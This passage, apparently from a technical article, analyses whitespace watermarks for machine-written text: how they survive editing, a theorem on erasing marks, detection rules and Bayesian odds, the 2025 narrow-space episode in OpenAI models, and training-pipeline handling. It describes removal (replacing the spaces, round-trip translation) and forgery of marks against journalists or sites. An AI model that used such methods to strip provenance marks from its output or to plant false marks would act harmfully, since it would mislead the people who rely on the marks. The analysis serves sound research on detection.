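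Human editors also scatter small corrections over a text, which is harder on a payload than one large cut. Suppose that each gap independently has a 10% chance of damage. A copy of "John" is then readable only if all 21 of its gaps escape:

```
One copy survives:               0.9^21           = 0.11
At least one of 17 survives:     1 − (1 − 0.11)^17 = 0.86
```

(The match with the 86% in the first row above is a coincidence.) The same calculation for other messages shows how quickly a longer one becomes fragile:

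| Mark in an article with 377 gaps | Gaps per copy | Complete copies | Survival, 10% of gaps damaged | Survival, 20% damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence mark | 1 | 377 | Practically certain | Practically certain |
| Two-byte model number | 13 | 29 | Over 99% | 81% |
| "John" | 21 | 17 | 86% | 15% |
| "John" with a four-byte checksum | 37 | 10 | 19% | 0.3% |

A longer message is harder to recover because each copy is more likely to contain an error and fewer copies fit in the text. The checksum, which is meant to detect damage, adds to the length and so makes both problems worse. A better decoder could compare the copies and take the most common character at each position, which would recover many messages even when every copy is damaged. Hellmeier and colleagues report that they are working on ways to restore broken messages.

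Branchetti's thesis shows the same pattern with a method that hides bits in the colour of spaces. The colours would not survive in plain text, but the method repeats the message in the same way. After a tenth of the characters were deleted at random, a 64-bit message was still readable in all 100 newspaper extracts, but a 256-bit message was readable in only 59. Branchetti chose random deletions as a worst case, because people normally delete whole words and leave other passages intact.

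A published test of Whitemark itself seems less favourable. In *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write stories, book reports and fake news, and attacked eight kinds of mark with typos, substitutions, paraphrase and translation. Whitemark scored 0.45 for robustness against changes to the finished text, compared with 0.51 for a statistical watermark called KGW. Half of this score measures the quality of the altered text, so it is not a survival rate. The researchers also replaced only about 60% of the spaces and used a detection threshold of 0.95, whereas Sato and colleagues' rule accepts a single U+2004. Whitemark's overall average was lower, at 0.40, but it includes two attacks that the researchers say cannot be applied to Whitemark.

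### Translation and paraphrase

Machine translation and paraphrasing remove the mark because the program writes new sentences with its own spaces. If the program is a chatbot whose provider also marks its output, the new text correctly gets a new presence mark, since a machine wrote it. A payload, however, would identify only the second model, so the developer could not tell that the first had produced an earlier version. If the program adds no mark, machine-written text enters the web unlabelled.

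When a person rewrites everything by hand, the mark arguably should disappear. Sato and colleagues argue that nobody needs to call such a text machine-generated. That is reasonable for the wording, but the facts and structure may still come from the model, so the case is less clear for someone worried about lost variety in training data.

### Whether any mark can be permanent

To support their claim that even elaborate watermarks can be removed, Sato and colleagues prove a theorem. It compares the text a model would write without a mark, the marked text it writes instead, and the text that remains after someone has tried to erase the mark. A loss function L measures how badly a text answers the prompt. The theorem makes these assumptions:

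- The mark costs little quality, raising the average loss by at most ε.
- The mark barely changes the meaning, so the marked and unmarked texts are at most a distance ε′ apart on average.
- Texts that are close together have similar losses. The difference in loss is never larger than the distance.
- The detector finds nearly all marked texts and never flags an unmarked one.

It follows that an eraser exists which always defeats the detector and raises the average loss by at most ε + ε′. The eraser replaces a marked text with the nearest text that the model could have written without a mark. The detector can't flag the replacement, because it never flags unmarked text. The original unmarked text is one of the candidates, so the nearest one is at least as close:

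```
L(erased) − L(unmarked)
   = [L(erased) − L(marked)]  +  [L(marked) − L(unmarked)]
   ≤  distance(erased, marked)    +  ε
   ≤  distance(unmarked, marked)  +  ε
   ≤  ε′ + ε                              (all on average)
```

Someone can remove Whitemark's mark by replacing every space with an ordinary one, which leaves the rest of the text unchanged. They don't need a secret key or any knowledge of how the mark works.

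Sato and colleagues show with a counterexample that the assumption about meaning is necessary. Their example has two prompts and three possible texts. Text 1 answers only the first prompt, text 2 only the second, and text 3 answers both equally well. The model writes text 1 or text 2 without a mark, depending on the prompt, but always writes text 3 with a mark, and the detector flags it. An eraser given only text 3 can't determine which prompt produced it. If it substitutes text 1 or text 2, it may give a useless answer, and if it leaves text 3 unchanged, the detector will flag it.

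Sato and colleagues conclude that a mark is hardest to erase when it changes what the text says, and that such marks suit essays better than translations or summaries because an essay question has many good answers. This is less reassuring in practice, since the person who wants to remove a mark often wrote the prompt and so knows which answer is acceptable.

The assumption that the detector never flags an unmarked text is also stronger than it looks. A model that picks its words partly at random has a tiny chance of writing almost any text, including texts that a statistical detector would flag. A detector that never flags anything such a model could write can therefore flag almost nothing. The theorem fits Whitemark better than the statistical watermarks it is meant to discredit, because Whitemark adds a character that the model practically never writes.

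A second version in the paper's appendix allows occasional false positives. Its eraser picks at random from the unmarked texts that could have corresponded to the marked one. This requires knowing how likely the marking system is to produce each possible text. Sato and colleagues suggest that a user could estimate these probabilities from samples, but for a text of more than a few words there are far too many possibilities.

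### Why the cost of removal still matters

Sato and colleagues use the theorem to justify a simple mark, arguing that an elaborate one can also fail and so isn't worth the added complexity. But the theorem shows only that an eraser exists, not how much computation it needs, and some marks may be far harder to remove than others. Removing a whitespace mark requires no language model or judgement, and it restores the original text exactly. To remove a statistical watermark, Sato and colleagues suggest translating the text into French and back, which requires another program and may introduce mistakes that somebody has to check for.

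A determined person can defeat either a whitespace mark or a statistical watermark with little effort, so the gap between them is smaller than this comparison suggests. Paraphrasing left KGW, a statistical watermark, detectable in only 3.5% of Liu, Cong and colleagues' texts. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (2026) explains that even one invisible character or typo can disturb such a watermark, because the detector then splits the text into different tokens. The difference is greater when nobody is trying to remove the mark. A plug-in that tidies spaces removes Whitemark by accident, but it doesn't change the word choices that carry a statistical watermark.

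For a developer who filters training data, such accidents are a bigger problem than evasion. The developer only needs the mark to survive in a good share of machine-written pages, whereas a teacher trying to catch a particular student needs it to survive in that student's essay. The developer can therefore tolerate some evasion as long as most publishers don't deliberately remove the mark. Most have no reason to remove it, because a page left out of training data still appears on the web and in search results.

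Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 33 of every 100 pages are machine-written, and all 33 were originally marked, but only 20 still have the mark when the crawler arrives. Removing those 20 leaves 13 machine-written pages among 80, or 16%. If a tenth of the publishers of those 20 pages had deliberately removed the mark, 18% of the remaining pages would be machine-written. If instead a publishing system behind half of the 20 pages had replaced the special spaces, the share would be 26%. A single popular program can let through more machine-written pages than many individual evaders because it removes the mark from every page it handles.

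Accidental removal is also easier to fix than deliberate removal. The company behind a publishing system has no interest in deleting the mark and might agree to leave U+2004 alone if providers asked. People who evade the mark on purpose would look for another way to do it.

That could change if the mark had consequences for publishers. A company that wants chatbots to know about its products already has some reason to remove the mark if developers discard marked pages. If search engines also ranked marked pages lower, the owner of the bicycle shop would have a reason too.

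## Reading the mark and judging what it proves

One line of code can find the space character U+2004 between the words of a crawled page. Finding it makes it more likely that a machine wrote the page but doesn't prove it, because typesetting software also produces unusual spaces and people can add them on purpose.

Sato and colleagues found no U+2004 in WMT-14, a standard collection of text for testing translation, and consider natural uses of the character extremely rare. But if 3,000 unmarked sentences contain no U+2004, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 sentences (at 95% confidence). The rate per web page could be higher, because a page usually has many more spaces than a sentence.

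### Three rules for reading a mark

The simplest rule is to treat a text as marked if U+2004 occurs anywhere in it. This detects even a two-word quotation, but a single stray U+2004 in a 5,000-word article also triggers it.

A stricter rule requires U+2004 in a minimum share of the gaps between words. Whitemark fills nearly all of them, whereas a typesetter who uses the character at all probably does so in a few places. This function returns the share and also the longest unbroken run of marked gaps:

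```python
import re

def marked_gaps(text):
    gaps = re.findall(r"(?<=\S)[ \u2004](?=\S)", text)
    share = gaps.count("\u2004") / len(gaps) if gaps else 0
    runs = re.findall("\u2004+", "".join(gaps))
    return share, max(map(len, runs), default=0)
```

A long run of marked gaps can reveal a pasted passage even when the overall share of marked gaps is low. If a 1,000-word essay includes one pasted paragraph of 100 words, only about 10% of the essay's gaps are marked, so a 50% threshold would miss the paragraph. But the paragraph has 99 marked gaps in a row, which ordinary typesetting is very unlikely to produce.

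A detector can also require a valid payload. Random data matches a four-byte checksum about once in 4.3 billion tries, so accidental hits are extremely rare. Innamark's repetition gives similar protection even without a checksum. Two copies of "John" match in all 20 digits, including the tag, while two random sequences of that length would match about once in a trillion tries. These checks miss more marks, however, because light editing that leaves a presence mark intact often destroys every copy of a longer message.

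| Rule | Shortest text it can recognise | What causes an accidental hit | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+2004 anywhere | 2 words | One stray character | Find-and-replace |
| U+2004 in at least half of 20 or more gaps | 21 words | Unusual spaces throughout the text | Find-and-replace |
| "John" with a four-byte checksum | 38 words | Practically nothing | The public encoder |
| Ed25519 signature | 262 words | Practically nothing | The provider's secret key |

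A secret pattern is another way to make forgery harder. The detector in *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* uses a secret key to determine which characters should be in which places, then counts the matches. The researchers set the threshold so that about 1% of trials without the mark would pass. However, the detector also needs the original text, which a developer who crawls the web doesn't have. A secret key is also a poor fit for a public label, because anyone who can check the pattern can also write it.

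### Where unusual spaces come from

French typography uses a narrow no-break space, U+202F, before question marks, exclamation marks and semicolons. Software that formats numbers for French readers often uses the same character to separate thousands. Typesetters put a thin space, U+2009, between a number and its unit. Web authors use the no-break space, U+00A0, to keep two words on one line, and some web editors insert it when a user types two spaces in a row. Anyone who pastes text from such a page may copy these characters without knowing it.

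Special space characters are very common in some kinds of text. For *Invisible to humans, visible to machines*, Czuma (2026) sampled 4,000 English-language research articles from 2024 at random from PubMed Central, an open archive of biomedical papers. At least one of four special spaces appeared in 27.2% of the abstracts, with the thin space in 17% and the no-break space in 15%. Some researchers may have used chatbots, but publishers' typesetting is a much more likely explanation for most of these characters.

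The thin space is also Innamark's digit 1, so a detector that treated any of Innamark's five characters as a mark would flag at least a sixth of these abstracts. Czuma did not count U+2004. It has few everyday uses and is probably much rarer, but a provider should measure its rate before relying on it. *FineFreq* (2025), which counts characters in multilingual web text without normalising it, is a possible starting point. A developer would still need the share of pages that contain the character, because a few pages full of it could account for most of the count.

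### What a hit is worth

Bayes' rule combines the natural rate with the share of pages that really carry the mark. Take 10,000 web pages and assume that machines wrote 2,000 of them, that half of these still have the mark, and that U+2004 occurs naturally in one human-written page in 10,000:

```
Machine-written pages with U+2004:   2,000 × 0.5     =  1,000
Human-written pages with U+2004:     8,000 × 0.0001  =      0.8

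Chance that a page with U+2004 is machine-written:
                         1,000 / (1,000 + 0.8)       =  99.9%
```

Under these assumptions a hit is nearly conclusive. The next table varies the natural rate and also shows what happens when only one machine-written page in a hundred has the mark, as it might in the first months after a small provider adopted it:

| Human-written pages with the character | Chance of machine writing if half of machine-written pages are marked | The same if 1% are marked |
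|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 93% | 20% |
| 17 in 100, like the thin space in Czuma's abstracts | 42% | 1.4% |

A natural rate of 1% is harmless if many providers write the mark, but if few do, four out of five hits are human-written pages. The detector's false positive rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show by itself how far to trust a hit.

The probability needed to act on a hit depends on how bad each mistake would be. If treating a human text as machine-written does harm F, and missing a machine-written one does harm M, acting is worthwhile when the probability that the text is machine-written exceeds F/(F + M). A developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad can act above 50%. A teacher who thinks a false accusation is 99 times as bad as a missed case needs 99%, so the 93% in the table is not enough without other evidence.

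A missing mark proves much less than a present one. In the worked example, 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 pages without U+2004 are machine-written, so not finding the character lowers the probability that a page is machine-written only from 20% to 11%. If just 1% of machine-written pages were marked, that probability would barely change.

Whether a special space survives also depends on how the text was obtained. Czuma compared the abstracts with the versions that four bibliographic services supply to programs. OpenAlex stores an abstract as a list of words and their positions, without the characters between words, so it lost every special space in the 1,085 abstracts that had any. Semantic Scholar kept the thin space in 93.8% of cases but the no-break space in only 8.4%. Czuma advises researchers to check what a service does to a character before they draw conclusions from its presence or absence.

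### The narrow spaces in ChatGPT's answers

In April 2025 many people believed they had found a whitespace mark in use. On 20 April the education company Rumi reported in a blog post that two new OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, left narrow no-break spaces in long answers. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* recounts that these characters looked like ordinary spaces and survived pasting into Google Docs. According to Aragon Research's *Unseen Marks*, they did not appear in the output of older models such as GPT-4o.

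Two days later Rumi added OpenAI's reply to the post. According to Aragon Research, OpenAI denied that the characters were a watermark and called them "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning". Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for answers that score well.

There was some reason to suspect that OpenAI was secretly marking its text. Simon Willison's link blog for *4th August 2024* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had developed a text watermark but not released it. In April 2023 the company had surveyed ChatGPT users, and 69% expected technology for detecting cheating to lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark. These answers gave OpenAI a reason not to mark its text, though a suspicious reader could see them as a reason to mark it secretly. Aragon Research suspected a watermark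 and argued that such systematic placement of the characters was unlikely to be random.

The systematic placement followed the rules of good typesetting. Commenters in the Hacker News discussion *New ChatGPT Models Seem to Leave Watermarks on Text* (2025) pointed out that the spaces in Rumi's examples were in phrases such as "2.5 billion", "Title I", "FY 2025" and "$8.7 billion". Careful typesetters use no-break spaces in these places so that a line does not end with "2.5" and leave "billion" for the next. A model that had learned this habit from well-typeset documents would do the same.

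The designer of a deliberate mark would have had little reason to put special spaces only in phrases with figures or numbered titles. An essay with few such phrases might go unmarked, and a payload would have very few places to store its digits. The placement doesn't rule out a deliberate mark, since a designer might have chosen these positions because a special space is least suspicious there. But the typographic explanation predicts this pattern, while the watermark explanation needs an extra assumption to fit it.

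Later reports suggest that use of the character spread beyond typography. A user called Patrik reported on OpenAI's forum that GPT-5 was putting it in headings, table header rows and sometimes ordinary prose. In several Mac applications the character was only about a fifth as wide as a normal space, which made the text hard to read. Patrik asked whether OpenAI was using it as a watermark. Another user had noticed the same thing and worked around it by telling the model not to use the character.

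These reports fit a learned habit better than either a strict typesetting rule or a competent watermark, which would not make text hard to read. OpenAI's later *Where the goblins came from* attributes another odd habit, its models' frequent mentions of goblins, to a reward signal used in training, which the company removed. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the habit persisted in that model. This makes OpenAI's explanation of the narrow spaces more plausible but doesn't prove it. No published evidence contradicts the company's denial that the spaces were a watermark, although it had an interest in denying it.

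Even an accidental trace can be evidence that a chatbot wrote a text. One of the Hacker News commenters who favoured the typographic reading conceded that a human author would almost never type a no-break space in "2.5 billion". In April 2025, a student essay in English full of these characters was therefore more likely than most to have come from a chatbot. Nobody could work out how much more likely, because nobody had published how often the models, word processors or websites produced the character. The models' rate could also change with the next release, and anyone could remove the characters by asking the chatbot, as another commenter reported doing.

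Other models produce different unusual characters. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh text, found non-breaking hyphens in 41.7% of the outputs of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Soft hyphens, which are normally invisible, occurred almost only in the human texts. If a rule had treated every invisible character as a sign of AI, most of the texts it flagged for soft hyphens would have been written by people.

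One such rule appears in Jarnach's *Find Invisible Unicode Characters aka “AI Watermarks”*, which offers a script that highlights no-break and zero-width characters and describes them as close to a bullet-proof way of detecting AI text because people do not normally type them. The same page lists pasted text and exports from Word and PDF among the characters' common sources, so they can end up in a person's essay without being typed.

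A provider that wants its mark to count as evidence therefore has to publish at least the character, where the software writes it, which products use it and from what date. With this information, a developer can estimate how many marked pages to expect and can dismiss a lone U+202F in "2.5 billion" because it doesn't fit the published pattern.

### Forged marks

Sato and colleagues present their method's ability to mark any text as an advantage, and suggest that a human journalist could use it to mark articles. That ability is a weakness in a label meant to show that a machine wrote the text, because Whitemark's function works just as well on a novel from 1850.

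Website owners may have the strongest motive to forge the mark. If developers leave marked pages out of training data, an owner who objects to AI training can have a whole site left out by replacing its spaces. If 5% of the human-written pages in the worked example carried forged marks, there would be 400 of them alongside the 1,000 genuine ones, and the chance that a hit is machine-written would fall from 99.9% to 71%. Developers who drop these pages lose good text, though its owners did not want to give it. Measurements of how much of the web is machine-written would suffer more, because they would count these human-written pages as model output.

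A third party can also mark someone else's work. On a wiki, a single edit could replace every space in an article, and other editors might not notice because the text would look almost the same. Someone who wanted to discredit a journalist could repost one of the journalist's articles with marked spaces and invite people to run the detector. The journalist could then point to the original page or an archived copy with ordinary spaces. A student accused because of a file that someone else had handled would need earlier drafts or the word processor's version history.

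A checksum in the payload doesn't prevent forgery, because the forger can run the same public encoder. Even a forger who doesn't understand the encoding can copy the spaces from a genuine chatbot answer, in order, between the words of another text, along with any name or model number they encode. Only a signature that covers the wording would expose such a transfer.

When filtering training data, it is probably best to accept some forgery and watch for signs of it, such as marks suddenly appearing on a site's pages from before 2022. The possibility of forgery is also a good reason never to accuse a person based on the mark alone.

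### Texts with more than one author

When a text contains a pasted machine-generated paragraph, the run of marked gaps shows where that paragraph begins and ends. A teacher can then ask about that paragraph rather than the whole essay, and a developer could remove it and keep the rest. The simple rule would flag the entire text.

Editing is harder to interpret. Suppose that a student writes every sentence and then asks a chatbot to correct the spelling. The chatbot returns the whole essay, and if its software marks everything it sends out, every gap will contain U+2004. The share of marked gaps then has little to do with how much of the wording came from the machine:

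| How the text came about | Gaps marked | Words the machine chose |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer, pasted unchanged | All | All |
| Human essay with one pasted paragraph in ten | About 10% | About 10% |
| Human essay after a spelling check by a chatbot | All | Very few |
| Chatbot answer, retyped by hand | None | All |

This is now a practical problem for watermarks in general. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that new Claude models would mark the text they generate, to comply with EU rules. Axios warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI signature even if they had used Claude only to clean up, translate or format them.

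Anthropic's watermark, however, is a pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic explains that it applies only to words Claude chooses, so a lightly proofread text may contain too few of them for anyone to detect Claude's involvement. A mark in the wording therefore becomes stronger as the model contributes more. A whitespace mark does not reflect how much the model contributed unless the provider designs it to. The provider's software could compare the answer with the user's text and leave unchanged sentences unmarked. This would be simple for a spelling check, but it would mark every sentence of a translation, even though all the ideas are the user's.

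Without that comparison, a genuine whitespace mark shows at most that the text passed through the provider's software. This may be enough to exclude a page from a training set, but it would be unfair to treat the mark as proof that the student did not write the essay.

### Language models as readers of the mark

Teachers and editors who don't write code might ask a chatbot whether a text contains a watermark. Hellmeier's December 2025 test of this approach used six models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 and Teuken 7B. The hidden message was always "Secret Message", and three experiments gave the models progressively more information. Of the ten watermarking methods tested, Innamark was the hardest to notice.

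In the first test, each model received only the text and had to answer yes or no to whether it contained a mark. There were eleven versions, ten marked and the unmarked original. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro classified all eleven correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 ten, and Teuken 7B two. The remaining two models also did much worse than the leading ones. Hellmeier concludes that such marks may be unsuitable where nobody is supposed to notice them.

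Ten of the eleven texts were marked, so a model that always answered yes would have scored ten. All six models correctly called the original unmarked, so none of them did this, but one unmarked text is far too few to estimate a false positive rate. The dummy text also contained no natural special spaces, so the experiment did not test how the models would judge a French newspaper article or a biomedical abstract.

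In the second experiment, the prompt named the method or the publication describing it and asked for the hidden message. No model recovered the full message in 60 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with "this is a secret message" for StegCloak and "secret" for UniSpaCh. These may be partial readings, or guesses based on the request for a secret message. Other models clearly invented answers, including "Hello Im Your Father" from Llama 3.3.

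In the third experiment, the models also received the source code, except Teuken 7B, whose input limit was too short. GPT-5 recovered the exact message from five of the ten methods, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from four, plus a fifth in lower-case letters. The other three models recovered none, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered with some version of "Hello" or "Hello World" seven times. Hellmeier expected later models to improve. Each model had one try per text, at a setting that makes answers vary, so the scores could change in a repeat test.

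The models had to decode the message without running code, a restriction that is unnecessary outside an experiment. A chatbot that can run programs could call a published decoder and report exactly which characters it found and where. Without such a tool, a chatbot may invent a message and present it in the same tone as a real one, so a teacher is better off with a web page that runs the simple search.

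## Using the mark in a training pipeline

A developer has to check for the mark before any step of the training pipeline turns U+2004 back into an ordinary space, and store the result outside the text. After that, the special spaces are no longer needed, and the developer should usually convert them to ordinary spaces.

### The order of the steps

1. Fetch the page and keep the raw file.
2. Extract the text, converting codes such as `&#8196;` into characters but leaving the spacing alone.
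3. Read the mark.
4. Record the result in a data field next to the text.
5. Replace the special spaces with ordinary ones, then normalise, filter and remove duplicates.
6. Tokenize.

Steps 2 to 5 take only a few lines of Python. The function `marked_gaps`, given earlier, returns the share of marked gaps and the longest unbroken run of them:

```python
def read_and_clean(page):
    text = extract_text(page)             # must leave U+2004 in place
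    share, longest = marked_gaps(text)
    return {
        "url": page.url,
        "marked_share": share,
        "longest_run": longest,
        "detector": "U+2004, version 1",
        "text": text.replace("\u2004", " "),
    }
```

Storing two numbers instead of a yes or no lets the developer change the threshold later without reading the pages again. At four bytes each, the numbers take up 80 gigabytes for ten billion pages, which is very little compared with the text. If the spaces also encode a model's name, the program has to decode it at step 3, because step 5 destroys the digits.

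Pipelines often find exact duplicates by comparing hashes, and a marked article has a different hash from the same article with ordinary spaces. Removing duplicates after step 5 solves this, but the developer must then choose a label for the copy that stays. One option is to count the text as marked if any copy was. If three websites publish the same chatbot answer and each has an even chance of losing the mark, the probability that at least one copy keeps it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for a single page.

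Under that rule, anyone could get a journalist's article dropped from the training data by reposting it with marked spaces. Using the label of the first copy crawled would make this harder, but crawlers don't always find the original first.

### Where today's tools would lose the mark

Step 2 is the likeliest place to lose it. In Python, `text.split()` breaks a text at every Unicode whitespace character, including U+2004, and programmers often tidy spacing with this line:

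```python
" ".join(text.split())
```

The line puts one ordinary space between words, which removes Whitemark and Innamark completely. Trafilatura, an open-source library that extracts the main text from web pages, tidies its output this way. jusText, an older library, does the same with a search pattern that matches any whitespace. FineWeb, a large open dataset of web text, used Trafilatura, and the Pile used jusText for its web pages. Either library would have removed the mark before any cleaning program ran. By contrast, ftfy, a library that repairs garbled characters, applies NFC by default, which leaves U+2004 in place.

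Li and colleagues tested the cleaning steps of six open datasets: C4, CCNet, the Pile, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb. They rebuilt each pipeline as closely as they could and passed a sentence through it with each of their 130 invisible characters. Five pipelines kept every character. The Pile's pipeline removed seven, namely U+FEFF and the six formatting characters from U+206A to U+206F.

This result provides little evidence about U+2004. The 130 characters are control and format characters, and most of them, including the zero-width space, don't count as whitespace in Python, so the tidying line above would leave them in place. The test also seems to have started from plain sentences, which would have skipped the extraction step. Zero-width characters may therefore be more likely than U+2004 to survive this stage, though security filters are more likely to target them elsewhere.

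Li and colleagues looked at how websites store the characters. Wikipedia's page source contained all 130 unchanged. Reddit's source stored all of them as escape codes, and LinkedIn's stored 105 that way, so a detector would miss them unless it decoded the page first. In a PDF with one common font, an extraction library recovered only 20 of the 130 characters, and with another font the file held only two.

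A quality filter can discard a page because of its mark. Li and colleagues warn that some pipelines may give text with invisible characters a lower score and exclude it. Whitemark could cause this more easily, because many filters reject pages whose average word is too long, and a filter that splits text only at U+0020 would count a marked paragraph as one word of several hundred letters. A developer who wants to drop marked pages might not mind, but one who wants to keep the good marked pages would lose them without any record of the reason.

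A developer who can't change the extraction library can decode the page and count U+2004 before extraction. This count is cruder because it includes menus and reader comments as well as the article. If someone has already extracted the text, the raw page may still exist. FineWeb, for example, lists each text's address and Common Crawl snapshot, so a developer can find the original page and run the detector on it. Doing this for the whole dataset would mean processing far more data than the extracted text alone.

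### What the tokenizer does to a surviving mark

Sato and colleagues' claim that Whitemark leaves perplexity unchanged is true only if the tokenizer merges the two kinds of space, which SentencePiece does by default. Merging them also erases the mark, so the model can't learn anything from it. If the tokenizer keeps the two spaces apart, the mark reaches the model, which then has to predict extra and unusual tokens.

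Whether a tokenizer preserves the mark depends on its settings as well as its library. Google's T5 uses a SentencePiece tokenizer with NFKC normalisation, which converts U+2004 to an ordinary space. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B also use SentencePiece, but their developers turned normalisation off and set the tokenizer to encode unfamiliar characters as bytes, so the mark survives. The byte-based tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 also preserve it.

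Li and colleagues measured the cost of such characters by inserting each of their 130 after a letter and counting the extra tokens:

| Tokenizer | No extra token | 1 extra | 2 or 3 extra | 4 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 6 | 124 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 11 | 14 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 5 | 29 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 0 | 4 | 126 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 11 | 55 | 64 |

T5's low numbers are probably misleading. Li and colleagues count the 124 characters as recognised, but T5 has a single token for anything missing from its vocabulary and most likely used it for nearly all of them. That token would show that an unusual character was present but not which one. The many fours in the other rows come mainly from tag characters, which take four bytes each.

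U+2004 takes three bytes, so a byte-based tokenizer needs one to three tokens for it. A 1,000-word article has 999 gaps between words. If the article normally takes about 1,300 tokens, the marked version takes roughly 2,300 to 4,300, so a developer who leaves the mark in pays two or three times as much to train on the same words.

The model might also learn to write the special spaces itself. This would do little harm in prose, where the mark would correctly label the text as machine-generated, but it would cause errors in program code. A model that wrote the mark only occasionally would also make it less useful to everyone else. The developer can avoid both problems by restoring the ordinary spaces at step 5.

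### What to do with a marked page

Dropping marked text is the simplest choice. It suits a developer who wants to avoid training on several generations of model output, but it also throws away good translations and summaries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data. A developer that uses such data may want to drop only the output of certain models, which requires a mark with a payload that identifies the model.

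The pipeline can also lower a marked page's weight, so that the training program samples it less often. If marked pages make up 15% of a corpus and the program samples them half as often, their share falls to 0.075/0.925, or about 8%. Lowering the weight makes sense when many hits are false. In the earlier example of a mark that few providers write and that occurs naturally on 1% of human pages, only one hit in five was machine-written. Dropping every hit would then discard four human pages for each machine-written one, whereas halving the weight would still let the program train on some of those human pages.

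A third approach is to keep the page but put a source tag in front of it, such as a line reading "machine-written". The model might then learn the facts in the text while connecting the text's style with the tag. The tag is absent when people use the model, so the model should write more like the untagged text.

Experiments with other tags suggest how to train a model on marked text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the website's domain name, for example "URL: en.wikipedia.org", above each document for the first 90% of pretraining. It used plain documents for the last 10%, because models trained only on tagged text performed worse when the tag was missing. A developer who tags machine-written pages would need a similar final stage, preferably made of text that never carried the mark. If that stage included machine-written pages with their tags removed,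 the model would learn to imitate them without any label showing that they were machine-written.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained on text tagged with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match a model trained on 100 billion tokens of untagged text, averaged over nine tests. Tags for quality, topic or format made no noticeable difference to training speed. A label with only two values, machine-written or not, looks more like a quality score than a web address, so it probably wouldn't speed up training either.

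*Beyond URLs* (2025) tested the parts of the address separately. The opening "https://", which is the same for nearly every page, did not account for the improvement, although it received much of the model's attention. The domain name and the rest of the address each helped, but less than the full address did. If the same applies to model output, a tag that names the model would be more useful than one that only marks the text as machine-written.

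Tags can also harm a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages so that the hidden features of each text were known exactly. Models trained with tags were worse at inferring those features from a short prompt, though they did better on later tasks when the prompt was long enough. A model that had relied on a tag might similarly be worse at inferring from one sentence what kind of text to continue.

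None of these four experiments tagged machine-written text, so it is still unknown whether a tag stops a model from imitating that text. Missing tags would weaken any such effect, because a model trained on many untagged machine-written pages would learn that untagged text often sounds machine-written too.

With a byte-based tokenizer, U+2004 left in the text would act as a kind of tag, repeated at every word. A single line at the top of the document labeling it as machine-generated serves the same purpose and uses only a few tokens.

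Finally, a developer can record the hits and leave the training data as it is. The records show how much marked text each site contributes and how the amount changes from month to month, which is useful to know before deciding whether to filter. This use also tolerates a poor detector. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, distinguish evidence about a single item from evidence about a whole collection. In their example, one document in 1,000 has a watermark, and the detector finds 90% of these but also flags 0.1% of the rest:

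```
Among 1,000,000 documents:
Correct hits:      1,000 × 0.9      =  900
False hits:      999,000 × 0.001    =  999

Share of hits that are correct:   900 / 1,899                      =  47.4%
Estimated share with the mark:    (0.001899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001)  =  0.1%
```

The last line applies the correction used earlier for web surveys and recovers the true share, even though most of the hits are false positives. But the correction needs an accurate false positive rate, and here a small error in it would ruin the estimate.

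Phan and colleagues also warn that a detector which accepts many keys is more likely to match ordinary text by chance. Whitespace marks have the same problem if every provider picks its own character. A detector that looks for five characters, each found naturally on one page in 10,000, could flag up to five human-written pages in 10,000. This is another reason for providers to agree on the same character.

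### How much filtering would achieve

Suppose that machines wrote half of a corpus, that providers marked 60% of this text, and that half of the marks are still there when the detector runs. The sum for 100 pages is short:

```
Machine-written pages:              50
Marked by the provider:             50 × 0.6   = 30
Still marked when the detector runs: 30 × 0.5  = 15

Pages left after dropping these:    100 − 15   = 85
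Machine-written pages among them:    50 − 15   = 35
Machine-written share:               35 / 85   = 41%
```

The developer removes 15% of the corpus, which lowers the machine-written share from 50% to 41%. A starting share of 50% matches Graphite's figure for new articles but is high for the web as a whole, where the surveys found that between a tenth and a third of English pages were machine-written. If the share started at 24%, as Visokay and colleagues measured across all languages, and the same proportion of machine-written text were marked, it would fall to 18%.

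Better coverage and better survival both help, and what counts is their product:

| Marked by providers | Marks that survive | Corpus removed | Machine-written share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 15% | 41% |
| 90% | 50% | 22.5% | 35% |
| 60% | 90% | 27% | 32% |
| 90% | 90% | 40.5% | 16% |

To get below 10%, the detector would have to find 89% of all machine-written pages. A voluntary mark seems unable to achieve that while open-weight models are widely used. Fixing a few extraction libraries might raise the mark's survival considerably, and far fewer people would have to agree to it than to get more providers to join.

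The value of reducing the synthetic share from 50% to 41% depends on how much harm synthetic text does. In the linear setting of *Strong Model Collapse*, the lowest error a model can reach grows with the square of the synthetic share, so this reduction would lower that minimum by about a third. The result may not carry over to large language models, but it suggests that a partial filter can be worthwhile even when it misses most machine-written pages.

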